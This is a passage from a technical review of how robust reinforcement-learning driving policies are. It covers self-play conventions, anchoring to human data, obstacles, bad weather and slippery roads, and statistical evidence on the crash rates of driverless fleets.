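Crashes into other road users explain little of the gap. Across three CARLA benchmarks, the transformer hit vehicles 15 times and a pedestrian once, a record the researchers consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's. The policies lost most of their points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules. They strayed from the route in 45% of the scenarios, apparently often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint.

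In 17% of the scenarios the policy became blocked. Sometimes it pulled out to pass the car ahead while another car was approaching, both cars braked in time, and then neither moved. Another copy of the policy might have backed off or squeezed past, but CARLA's rule-based car did neither, and the policy had apparently not learned to resolve the standoff alone. This would be a success if only collisions counted, but on a real road it would block traffic in both directions. Robotaxis have also stalled together on public streets.

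The transformer used the trick described earlier, getting round a red-light line by way of the oncoming lane. The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would remove the incentive. But the trick accounts for only a minority of the red-light violations. The rest probably arose because CARLA also penalises a car that crosses the line legally and is still entering the junction when the light turns red. Gigaflow had almost no violations, although as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, it modelled traffic lights in much the same way. They cannot explain the difference.

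The Tartu results show how much can go wrong when another team follows Gigaflow's general method with fewer resources. They don't refute Gigaflow, because Tartu's networks were smaller and had far less training. Gigaflow also had an advantage on this benchmark because it trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps.

A test at junctions shows the private conventions. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where that car should give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so the cars were evidently using some other cue to decide which went first. This can work among copies, but a human driver on the side road would not expect the main-road car to stop, and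 a human driver on the main road would not expect the side-road car to pull out.

Randomised reward weights also show how much one car's safety depends on the others. In the last part of the transformer's training, drivers in the lowest tenth of the collision-penalty range were involved in 49% of all collisions between vehicles. If drivers met at random, about 19% of pairs would include at least one of them. The other driver's collision penalty made little difference, so a careful driver could not fully make up for a careless one.

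### Anchoring the policy to human driving

One remedy is to give the policy a reason to adopt human conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small network to imitate recorded drivers and then freeze it as an anchor. During self-play, they add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L(PPO) + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

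L(PPO) is the usual loss for proximal policy optimisation, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ is 0.075. The policy can still choose any action, but departing from what a person would probably do has to earn enough extra reward to offset the KL penalty. In the two-car example, both rules earn the copies the same reward, so a weak preference for the human rule would be enough to determine which one they learn.

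Anchoring the policy to 30 minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collision rate among replayed human trajectories from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. With three hours of data the rate was 0.6%, and 30 hours brought no further improvement. The drop in severe crashes may be the most relevant result for worst-case robustness. In 10,000 test scenes, the policy without an anchor had about 50 at-fault collisions that changed its car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes considerably more likely. The anchored policy had about one.

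Although the collision figures improved, the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with 30 minutes of data. In the 200 most interactive scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate was still 2.1–2.8%, but a few of those crashes followed cut-ins that left almost no chance to react.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against replayed humans instead of copies. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% among replays but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. So overfitting also occurs without self-play, and a policy tends to do best with the partners it trained with.

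*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger anchor, a reference model trained on a large set of human driving data. The model receives the full scene, while each self-play car receives only its surroundings. At every step, the model estimates how likely a person would be to take each possible action. SPACeR can reward a car for choosing likely actions and penalise it when its probabilities across all possible actions differ from the model's. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. On Waymo's measure of realism, which runs from 0 to 1, ordinary self-play scored 0.71, SPACeR 0.74 and the best imitation model 0.77.

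Realism is an imperfect guide to safety. Chang and colleagues found that a car scored lower for driving safely straight on when the recorded driver had turned into a car park, because the measure compares simulated driving with the recording. A car can even score higher for repeating an apparent collision caused by sensor noise. Anchors also help little in emergencies. Recordings contain few of them, so the reference model's estimate of what a person would do is likely to be poor, and the penalty might discourage the hard swerve that the car needs.

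### More varied practice

Another remedy is to make the simulated world less uniform. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) criticises Gigaflow for training on a small family of synthetic maps, using one model of vehicle motion for everything from pedestrians to lorries, and leaving out roadworks and crashed vehicles. The paper's simulator, also called TerraZero, uses real road layouts from several cities. It adds parked cars, construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross where they shouldn't, all controlled by rules, and gives lorries their own tyre model. The training also mixes different policies, so a car doesn't always meet an exact copy of itself.

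The researchers report that one TerraZero policy, trained without human examples, scored highest on the standard test of the nuPlan driving benchmark. This is weaker evidence about interaction than it sounds, because Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner can do well on the same test mostly by following its lane and checking for collisions. *SHRED* (2026) adds further variety by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and destinations as well as separate rules of motion.

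Variety in traffic doesn't help a car that misperceives its surroundings. Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive lists of objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to images with self-play DAgger. In DAgger, a student network drives while a teacher supplies the action the student should have taken, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. This needs far less simulated experience than reinforcement learning directly from images. The paper reports that the driving skill carried over to real-world observations after a small adjustment to perception. But those observations came from a benchmark, which doesn't respond to the car as real traffic would.

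### Robust methods for intersections

Training with Gigaflow's random driving styles prepares a policy for a range of drivers, but it still maximises the average reward over that range. Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning instead maximises reward under the worst actions the other drivers might take. In 2019 Li, Wu and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called M3DDPG, in which each agent learns as if the others' actions had shifted slightly in the direction that harms it most. They tested it in simple games with moving dots, not in traffic.

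In the two-car example, whether the car goes or waits at an intersection depends on the size of the shift the method allows for. Suppose the other car has always given way in training, but the robust calculation allows a 2% chance that it won't. Going is then worth −10.2 in the worst case, as it was for the fast car on the bend. Waiting is worth 0, because the worst that can happen is that the other car waits too, so the car waits. If the calculation allows only a 0.5% chance, going is worth about 5 and the car goes.

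If two copies both use the 2% calculation, both wait, so the caution that prevents a crash with an unfamiliar driver leaves them stuck. A useful method for intersections would have to train the car against drivers who fail to give way and drivers who wait too long. It would also have to let the car gather information, for instance by edging forward and watching whether the other car slows.

### Copies, other companies' cars and people

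Researchers have tested interaction among cars that share a policy far more than any other kind. Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents, BehaviorBench's near-zero collision rate and the collision-free Tartu junctions all come from such tests. This kind of interaction would matter on real roads if one company's cars met each other often, but even cars in a large fleet spend most of their time among other drivers.

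None of these studies runs the driving software of two companies on the same simulated road. BehaviorBench comes closest. Its self-play policy caused more collisions in every other kind of traffic than among copies of itself. One of those other kinds was traffic controlled by a second self-play policy, which the same team had trained in the same simulator with different rewards. Two companies' policies would probably differ more than these two do. Chang and colleagues ran 38 planners in traffic controlled by SPACeR, but they built or trained those planners for the experiment, which was meant to find out whether the traffic was good for testing planners.

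To test how policies interact with people, researchers have used recordings and models of human drivers. BehaviorBench's self-play policy had its highest at-fault collision rate among recorded drivers, but that may be partly because recorded drivers can't react. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far results with replays and rule-based cars carry over to the road. None of these experiments included a person in a driving simulator or on a test track who could respond to the policy's car.

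Pedestrians have been studied even less. Sisask and colleagues placed a pedestrian beside a crosswalk in 64 scenes, and the car driven by their policy stopped to let the person cross in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The simulated pedestrians kept to a fixed path, but a real one might stop or step back on seeing that the car wasn't slowing, which could put them in the path of a car trying to pass behind them.

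## Experiments with obstacles, bad weather and slippery roads

In the crosswalk tests, the policy received the pedestrian's exact position and drove on a dry road. In other conditions, a parked van may hide the pedestrian, heavy rain may shorten the camera's detection range, and ice may prevent the car from stopping in time. Researchers have tested obstacles, poor visibility and poor grip mostly one at a time and mostly in simulators.

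### An obstacle course with unknown friction

Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, tested robust planning on a small obstacle course. A simulated point has to reach a goal by pushing itself up, down, left or right. Friction slows it by an unknown amount, which differs between horizontal and vertical movement. The reward at each step rises as the point nears the goal and drops to zero if it touches an obstacle.

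The ordinary planner and the robust planner both estimate friction from the point's motion. The ordinary planner treats its best estimate as correct. The robust planner keeps every friction value that fits the measurements at a chosen confidence level. For each sequence of pushes, it calculates a box containing every position the point could reach, and it scores the sequence by the worst position in the box. The range of friction values narrows as measurements come in, so the boxes shrink and the robust planner can take a more direct route.

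The table gives the results of 100 runs. DQN is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Agent | Runs with a collision | Worst return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows the friction | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary planner | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Robust planner | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| DQN | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 |

The robust planner's average return is 6% below the ordinary planner's, but its worst run scores nearly four times as high. The collision rates alone are weaker evidence, because a difference between zero and four crashes could be luck. An agent that crashed 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash.

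Another of their tests, which had a clearer result, simulated a car crossing an intersection when the other vehicles' routes were unknown. A planner that used only the best-fitting route for each vehicle crashed in 33% of runs, while the robust planner, which prepared for every possible route, had no crashes.

The comparison with DQN is less fair because DQN started with no knowledge of how the point moves, while the planners started with the correct equations and only had to estimate the friction values. DQN had about 900 collisions in 3,000 training runs on the obstacle course. Leurent and colleagues warn that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of those equations. Their method also treats friction as if it could change from moment to moment, although it is constant in the test. This makes the planner more cautious than it needs to be, and the same simplification made the road with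 two windy bends look worse than it was.

### Getting past a blocked lane

Obstacles on a real road often require decisions that a moving point never faces, such as whether to wait or to drive round them through the oncoming lane. The interPlan benchmark tests such decisions with 80 hand-made scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, including accident sites, construction zones, parked vehicles, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their self-play policy and hybrid planner on it. The table compares the results with scores on nuPlan's ordinary scenes. All scores are out of 100, and DiffusionPlanner was trained by imitation.

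| Planner | Ordinary scenes | interPlan | Avoiding collisions (interPlan) | Keeping a safe time to collision (interPlan) | Progress along route (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 92.1 | 41.7 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 44.9 |
| Self-play policy | 67.2 | 42.1 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 69.6 |
| Hybrid planner | 92.5 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 91.3 | 44.1 |
| DiffusionPlanner | 82.8 | 25.8 | – | – | – |

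The top three drive differently but have nearly equal scores. With 80 scenarios worth at most 1.25 points each, their order could depend on one or two scenes. PDM cannot change lanes, so it tends to stay behind an obstacle. The self-play policy gets much further along the route but often comes dangerously close to other vehicles. It also scored only 61 for driving in the correct direction, although a car sometimes has to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The hybrid does best on collisions but covers no more of the route than PDM.

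Planners can score above 43 on interPlan. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports 51.9 for a version of PDM that is allowed to move further from the centre of its lane. By contrast, *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) found that giving PDM perfect knowledge of where other vehicles would go raised its score only from 42.5 to 47.0. PDM does need some prediction of other vehicles' movements, since it scored 15.7 with none. But once it has a rough prediction, it seems to gain more from considering a wider choice of paths than from predicting traffic better.

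More ordinary driving data doesn't solve the problem either. According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), the planner STR2 scored among the best on ordinary nuPlan scenes by using a larger network and more recorded driving, yet it barely beat PDM on interPlan. The paper attributes this to the shortage of unusual scenes in the recordings. The SAH-Drive planner combines a rule-based planner for routine driving with a learned one that takes over when its plan scores higher, for instance to overtake an illegally parked vehicle.

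interPlan's eighty scenarios are too few for both training and testing. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which refines planners through self-play, uses interPlan's tools to build more rare scenes. These are meant to be dangerous but recoverable, so that a crash can be attributed to the planner, whereas some crashes in hostile-traffic tests may be unavoidable.

A policy can also hit an obstacle because the obstacle is missing from its input. In CARLA, the box that represents a lamp post extends over the lane. Sisask and colleagues left such objects out of their policies' observations because they were hard to represent, and the policies occasionally drove into them. The researchers also reviewed 56 failures in scenes from the Waymo recordings. In 13% of these, the policy left too little room when passing another vehicle, and in 32% it hit the edge of the road.

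### Pedestrians behind parked vehicles

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away. With half a second to react and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 9 metres. At 50 km/h it needs 21 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. Better braking after the pedestrian appears would help a little, but the outcome depends mostly on the car's speed while the road still looked empty.

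Training with a perfect list of objects can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. If the list includes pedestrians behind vans, an empty list means the road is empty, and the policy has no reason to slow down. On a real car, the list may be empty only because the sensors cannot detect what is behind the van. Sisask and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their policies and say that future training must include hidden objects and detection errors.

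Even with hidden pedestrians in training, the reward might not favour enough caution. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over 20 metres adds about one second, which reduces the Tartu reward by about 0.05. If hitting a pedestrian carried the same penalty as hitting a vehicle, a crash at 33 km/h would subtract 1.9 at the highest setting, plus any reward the car would have earned afterwards. Slowing would then raise the average return only if at least one van in every 40 or 50 hid someone about to step out. Real pedestrians step out far less often than that, so a policy that maximised this reward would drive past at 50 km/h.

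Reinforcement learning can teach a car to check for traffic before entering a junction. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Isele, Rahimi and colleagues trained simulated cars to approach junctions with a blocked view, and explored policies that moved the car to see more. Creeping forward is easier to learn than slowing down beside a parked van, because it soon shows whether the road is clear. A parked van usually hides nobody, so a car that slows down for it rarely gets any sign that slowing was worthwhile.

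### What rain and fog do to the sensors

The CARLA simulator's weather settings change the images but not the tyres' grip, so it is easy to confuse the effects of bad weather on sensing with its effects on grip. Unless the researchers lowered the friction themselves, a policy that copes with a CARLA storm has only been shown to handle poor visibility on a road with the grip of a dry one.

*Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA, using object positions from simulated lidar and traffic lights detected in camera images. Depending on the conditions, the observations differed from the truth by 3% to 18%. In rain, for example, traffic-light detection was wrong 13% of the time on average. The table shows the percentage of driving time when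 the car's time to collision was below four seconds.

| Policy's input | Normal | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent moments and the present | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Present only | 2.2 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 2.9 |

Fog made risky moments nearly six times as common for the better policy, while darkness made little difference. A short memory reduced risky moments by about a third in rain but only by 15% in fog. This may be because errors in rain vary from moment to moment and partly cancel out, whereas fog can hide the same distant car for several seconds. Xia and colleagues don't break down the errors in a way that would confirm this. Four seconds is a fairly generous threshold, and they give no crash rates for each kind of weather, so the table is better evidence of reduced safety margins than of accidents.

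In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2025) measured how far ahead a camera system could detect a car. Guo trained a detector on simulated images of rain, fog, wet roads and darkness, then placed a red saloon on a straight road at distances of up to 120 metres, in five-metre steps. The detector recognised the car at up to 65 metres on average in the simulated towns where it had trained, and at up to 54 metres in unfamiliar towns. A detector that hadn't trained on bad weather recognised the car only up to 42 metres away.

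Wet and rainy nights were the worst conditions, probably because the road reflected street lamps and headlights. In the heaviest rain at night, the range fell to about 40 metres in familiar towns and 35 metres in unfamiliar ones, compared with 20 to 25 metres for the untrained detector. The trained detectors often did best in fog. Guo suggests that thin fog makes a vehicle stand out from its background. The result might equally come from how CARLA draws fog, and engineers would need to check it on real images before relying on it.

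### Keeping a lane in snow

Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, combined poor visibility with lower grip. They trained policies in CARLA to keep a car in its lane, while an adversary blended its own commands into the policy's:

executed command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command

The experiments use α = 0.1. If the policy steers right at 0.3 of the full range and the adversary steers fully left, the car steers right at 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17. The policy therefore has to keep the car in its lane even when the car turns less or more than the policy commanded.

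The researchers also added artificial snowflakes to the camera images and removed some of the lane markings. They trained at a friction coefficient of 0.6 and tested at 0.5, on 50 randomly chosen routes. The table gives the root-mean-square error in lane position, a kind of average that gives more weight to large errors.

| Policy | Error in metres |
|---|---|
| No adversary (DDPG) | 0.42 |
| Adversary | 0.34 |
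| Adversary and memory | 0.27 |
| Adversary and direct use of camera images | 0.23 |

Adding the adversary reduced the error by 19%. The rest of the drop from 0.42 to 0.23 metres came from changes to the network. The lanes were 3.5 metres wide, which leaves a car 1.8 metres wide with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The error is an average, and the paper doesn't report how often the car strayed that far. It also doesn't report driving speeds, although speed largely determines whether a car slides.

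The test road wasn't very slippery, either. Its friction coefficient was 0.5, whereas Guo uses 0.60 for a dry road, 0.40 for rain, 0.28 for snow and 0.18 for ice. Published values vary, but on that scale the road was between dry and wet. Aghdasian and colleagues describe it as similar to ice or packed snow, which seems to greatly overestimate how well tyres grip those surfaces.

Blended commands also don't fully reproduce a slide, because the policy can cancel the adversary's influence by steering harder. On ice, once the front tyres are sliding, turning the wheel further doesn't turn the car more sharply and may make it harder to regain grip. A policy that has learned to correct every deviation with more steering could therefore respond wrongly to a slide. Training with lower friction in the simulator would teach it to respond differently, provided that the car goes fast enough to slide.

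The researchers then ran two policies on a small robotic car. They built a track from mats with lane markings, covered some of the markings, scattered artificial snow and added patches of oil. After further training on recordings of real driving, both policies could follow the track. The policy that used camera images directly kept a steadier path and recovered better from disturbances, but the paper gives no measurements.

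A test on a model car can show that the software runs on real hardware and tolerates real camera noise, but not how a full-size car would behave when it slides, because the tyres, suspension and weight transfer are so different. A model car also reaches the limit of its grip at a much lower speed, where a mistake does little harm. Both policies in this test had trained with an adversary, so the test doesn't show whether that training helped on the oil.

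### When the surface changes without warning

The simulated tests of the Tartu policies, the snow policies, Leurent's moving point and Guo's speed controller kept friction constant during each drive. A sudden change in friction, such as a patch of ice on a shaded bridge, is a different problem because the car has already set its speed. In these tests, only the model car crossed from a normal surface to a slippery one.

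Domain randomisation, as in Tartu, trains a policy on a range of surfaces, but the policy's input doesn't include which surface it is on. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the fastest possible speed is 67 km/h at the bottom of the Tartu friction range and 91 km/h at the top. The transformer policy receives only the current observation, so it can't infer its grip from how the car behaved a second earlier and has to use one speed for the whole range. The Deep Sets policy has a form of memory that might let it do better, but Sisask and colleagues don't test this.

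Extending the training range to include ice wouldn't necessarily make either policy safe on ice. If ice were rare in training, the policy might still crash on it occasionally, and if ice were common, the policy might drive slowly everywhere. The policy needs some information about grip to avoid both problems.

A car can estimate grip while driving. Leurent's robust planner does something similar, starting cautiously and taking shorter routes as its estimate improves. But the planner controls a moving point, and friction is modelled as a drag that slows the point whenever it moves, so every movement provides a measurement. A tyre's grip is harder to measure because it is an upper limit on the force the tyre can apply to the road. Braking gently at 1 m/s² shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1, which is true of both ice and dry asphalt. To find out more, the car has to brake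 or turn harder, and on ice that may make it slide.

*Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving* (Spielberg, Brown and colleagues, 2019) offers some evidence that a learned model can pick up subtler signs of a slippery road. Its network predicts a car's motion from a short history of the car's movements and commands. After training on data from dry roads and snow, the network made suitable predictions on either surface without a separate estimate of friction. However, it was trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and telling snow from dry road is easier than detecting a patch of ice on first contact.

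Even a perfect estimate of friction can come too late. Suppose a car enters an icy bend with a 50-metre radius at 50 km/h, and the friction coefficient is 0.1. It would have to slow to 25 km/h to stay on the road, which takes about 73 metres of braking on ice, even in a straight line. If the ice starts at the bend, detecting it after the first slip doesn't help much.

The remaining option is to slow down before the grip is known. Guo's method starts from the rule that the car should always be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. On a flat road with friction μ and detection distance d, the highest speed that allows this is √(2μgd), ignoring reaction time. The table applies this formula to Guo's friction values and two detection distances, 65 metres for light rain in familiar towns and 34 metres for heavy rain in unfamiliar towns.

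| Surface | Highest speed, detecting at 65 m | Highest speed, detecting at 34 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (0.60) | 100 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Rain (0.40) | 81 km/h | 59 km/h |
| Snow (0.28) | 68 km/h | 49 km/h |
| Ice (0.18) | 55 km/h | 39 km/h |

Poor visibility and poor grip each lower the safe speed, and together they lower it further. A test that varies only one of them will therefore give speeds too high for a road with both. Slope also affects the safe speed, which changed by 20 to 25 km/h in Guo's braking simulations over slopes from 5° downhill to 5° uphill.

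Guo then designed a reinforcement learning controller around the rule. Its reward penalises any departure from the calculated speed and adds a large penalty whenever the braking distance exceeds the detection distance. But the controller receives the friction coefficient as an input, so it doesn't have to work out whether the road is icy. Guo also dropped ice from the training, although the rule would matter most there, because the controller's speed on ice was much the same as that of a version without the rule.

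The method also depends heavily on choosing the right row of the table. Suppose a car can detect obstacles 34 metres away and drives at 59 km/h because it treats the road as wet, but the surface is ice. It would need about 76 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle at 44 km/h. Air temperature, weather reports and warnings from vehicles ahead could help a car choose a more cautious row before it starts to slide. The car could then speed up again as it gathered evidence of good grip.

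### Learned control on full-size cars

The strongest evidence that a learned policy can handle a sliding car comes from drifting, which means deliberately cornering with the rear tyres sliding. In *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator with a car model built from recorded driving data, then ran it on a Toyota GR Supra and a Lexus LC 500 without retraining. The cars drifted through changing sequences of waypoints, with a path error as low as 10 centimetres. At times they pointed as much as 63° away from their direction of travel, an angle at which most drivers would have lost control.

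Such control can require little real data. In *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023), Djeumou and colleagues trained a model of tyre forces on less than three minutes of driving. A conventional planner using this model drifted a Supra at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and followed its path about four times as accurately as the same planner with a standard tyre formula. The study did not use reinforcement learning for this result, but a better tyre model would also make a better training simulator.

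In the study by Spielberg and colleagues, a full-size test car also followed its path better with the learned model than with a physical one. These experiments used real tyres, suspensions and weights, so they answer an important doubt left by the model car. They don't show that a car could recover from an unexpected slide. A drifting car starts its slide on purpose, with plenty of space and no other traffic, whereas a commuter's car that hits ice has to recognise the slide, regain grip and stay in a lane perhaps 3.5 metres wide.

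Pek and Althoff's BMW tests included emergencies, but they evaluated a safety program instead of a learned policy, and the hardest swerve needed far more grip than ice provides. The full-size experiments thus tested sliding and emergencies only separately, and the sliding tests had no traffic.

### Hazards in combination

Standard tests tend to present hazards separately. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) lists five scenario categories in CARLA's public tests. In one, the car loses control on a bad road surface or after meeting an obstacle and has to return to its lane. Blocked lanes, crossing pedestrians and right-of-way conflicts mostly fall into other categories. Separating hazards makes failures easier to diagnose, but a good score in each category doesn't show that a planner could handle a pedestrian and a slippery road together.

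*WZPlanner* (2026) comes closer, with 76 roadworks scenarios, each run in clear daylight, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. One system had the highest driving score, while another completed the most routes successfully. CARLA's weather changes only the images, so the storms test whether a car can recognise and pass a work zone in poor visibility, but not whether it can stop on a wet road.

None of the learned policies described here has been tested with a hidden pedestrian on a slippery road, or with a change of grip in dense traffic. Floodwater can hide the road surface as well as reduce grip. The hostile-traffic experiments also assumed good grip, and their results could be very different on slippery roads. In rare recorded scenes, even policies trained with ADV-0 often ended up in situations where only braking harder than 6 m/s² would prevent a crash. On a wet road with a friction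 coefficient of 0.4, no car can brake harder than about 3.9 m/s².

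## Statistics: estimating how often rare failures happen

The experiments with hostile traffic, hidden pedestrians and ice show that a policy can fail in these conditions, but not how often it would fail on real roads. Measuring that rate by driving and counting failures takes an enormous distance for the worst crashes, because even average human drivers cover about 92 million miles for every death.

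### The rule of three

If a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn equals 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would therefore have at least one fatal crash in n miles more than 95% of the time. If it has none, engineers can put its rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gave the earlier limit of 0.6% after 500 runs through the bend without a slide, since 3/500 is 0.6%.

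*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

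A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Measuring a death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer fleet would have to drive farther to record that many deaths.

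Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding millions a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. This doesn't complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has driven too little to compare deaths alone meaningfully. Its total also combines many versions of its software and hardware, whereas the rule of three assumes a constant failure rate. A company that retrained its policy would have to start again from zero miles to get equally strong evidence for the new version alone.

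### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Injuries are common enough that their rates can be compared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing, so the main comparisons cover only Waymo.

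The table shows Waymo's own figures alongside those from *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The crash counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the intervals come from the standard formula for counts of rare events.

| Crashes involving Waymo cars | Miles (millions) | Number | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
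|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 271.3 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 50 | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |

These reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. But the intervals account only for chance, and most of the uncertainty comes from comparing Waymo with human drivers. Until June 2025 companies had to report even very minor collisions, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

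Teoh and colleagues dealt with the same problem by reading every crash description from 2021 to 2024 and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They assumed nobody would have called if, for instance, someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. Their answers are a matter of judgement, but the researchers had no stake in Waymo's success and still found far fewer crashes than expected.

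The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, apart from Austin, where IIHS had very little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Part of the gap may come from the human benchmark. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people crash more, while IIHS uses the whole urban area. The analyses also count different kinds of crashes, so both figures could be right. IIHS's result for Austin, 4% more crashes than human drivers, is very weak evidence because, according to Collision Repair Mag, it rests on about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had only two or three such crashes.

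The rule of three also helps in interpreting Waymo's results for single cities. In Atlanta, its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. Zero crashes is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

Empty cars make driverless vehicles' injury figures look better, because nobody inside can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless vehicle had passengers, so occupancy accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone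 is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good reason to think empty cars explain only part of Waymo's advantage.

Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on which crashes were counted. A language model classified the crash descriptions and made many mistakes, but it tended to label too many as single-vehicle crashes, so the true share is probably lower. Waymo's own data show the same pattern, with two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72. This matters for robustness because a car sliding off an icy bend would usually be counted as a single-vehicle crash. The result is encouraging for the roads these fleets use, but those roads had hardly any ice.

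The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It shows whether replacing the average driver would reduce crashes, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't compare its crash rate with that of such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims and used drivers of newer cars as a stricter benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

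Waymo's method has passed peer review, most recently in a study of its first 56.7 million miles, but the update to 271.3 million miles has not. All these results describe a complete service, with its sensors, rule-based checks and remote staff, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Why a good average says little about storms

Waymo's cities have little snow, so neither its mileage nor its human benchmark includes much driving in snow. A service can also pause in bad weather, as Waymo's has done during floods. Such pauses barely distort the overall comparison with human drivers. If people crash four times per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 times per million miles in storms, and storms account for 1% of their miles, their average is 4.08 crashes per million miles, 2% higher than if they had not driven in storms.

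If a fleet parks whenever a storm arrives, its average crash rate doesn't show how safely it would drive in one. The published figure would be the same whether the fleet would crash ten times or a thousand times per million miles in storms.

Driving through storms would provide only limited evidence of safety in them. If 1% of Waymo's miles had been in storms, the fleet would have driven 2.7 million storm miles. Even if none of them had involved a serious injury, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 1.1 per million miles, about five times the human average in all weather. Showing that the rate in storms was below that average would take about 14 million storm miles without a serious injury, or 1.4 billion miles in total. Ice on a bend or a flooded underpass is rarer than a storm and would require still more total miles.

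### Searching for likely failures

Simulators can supply more miles, but in ordinary simulation most of them contain no failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 800 million simulated runs at an intersection, which took three weeks and produced about 5,000 crashes, or one in every 160,000 runs. The simulated car followed a simple driving formula, and a better driver would presumably have crashed less often.

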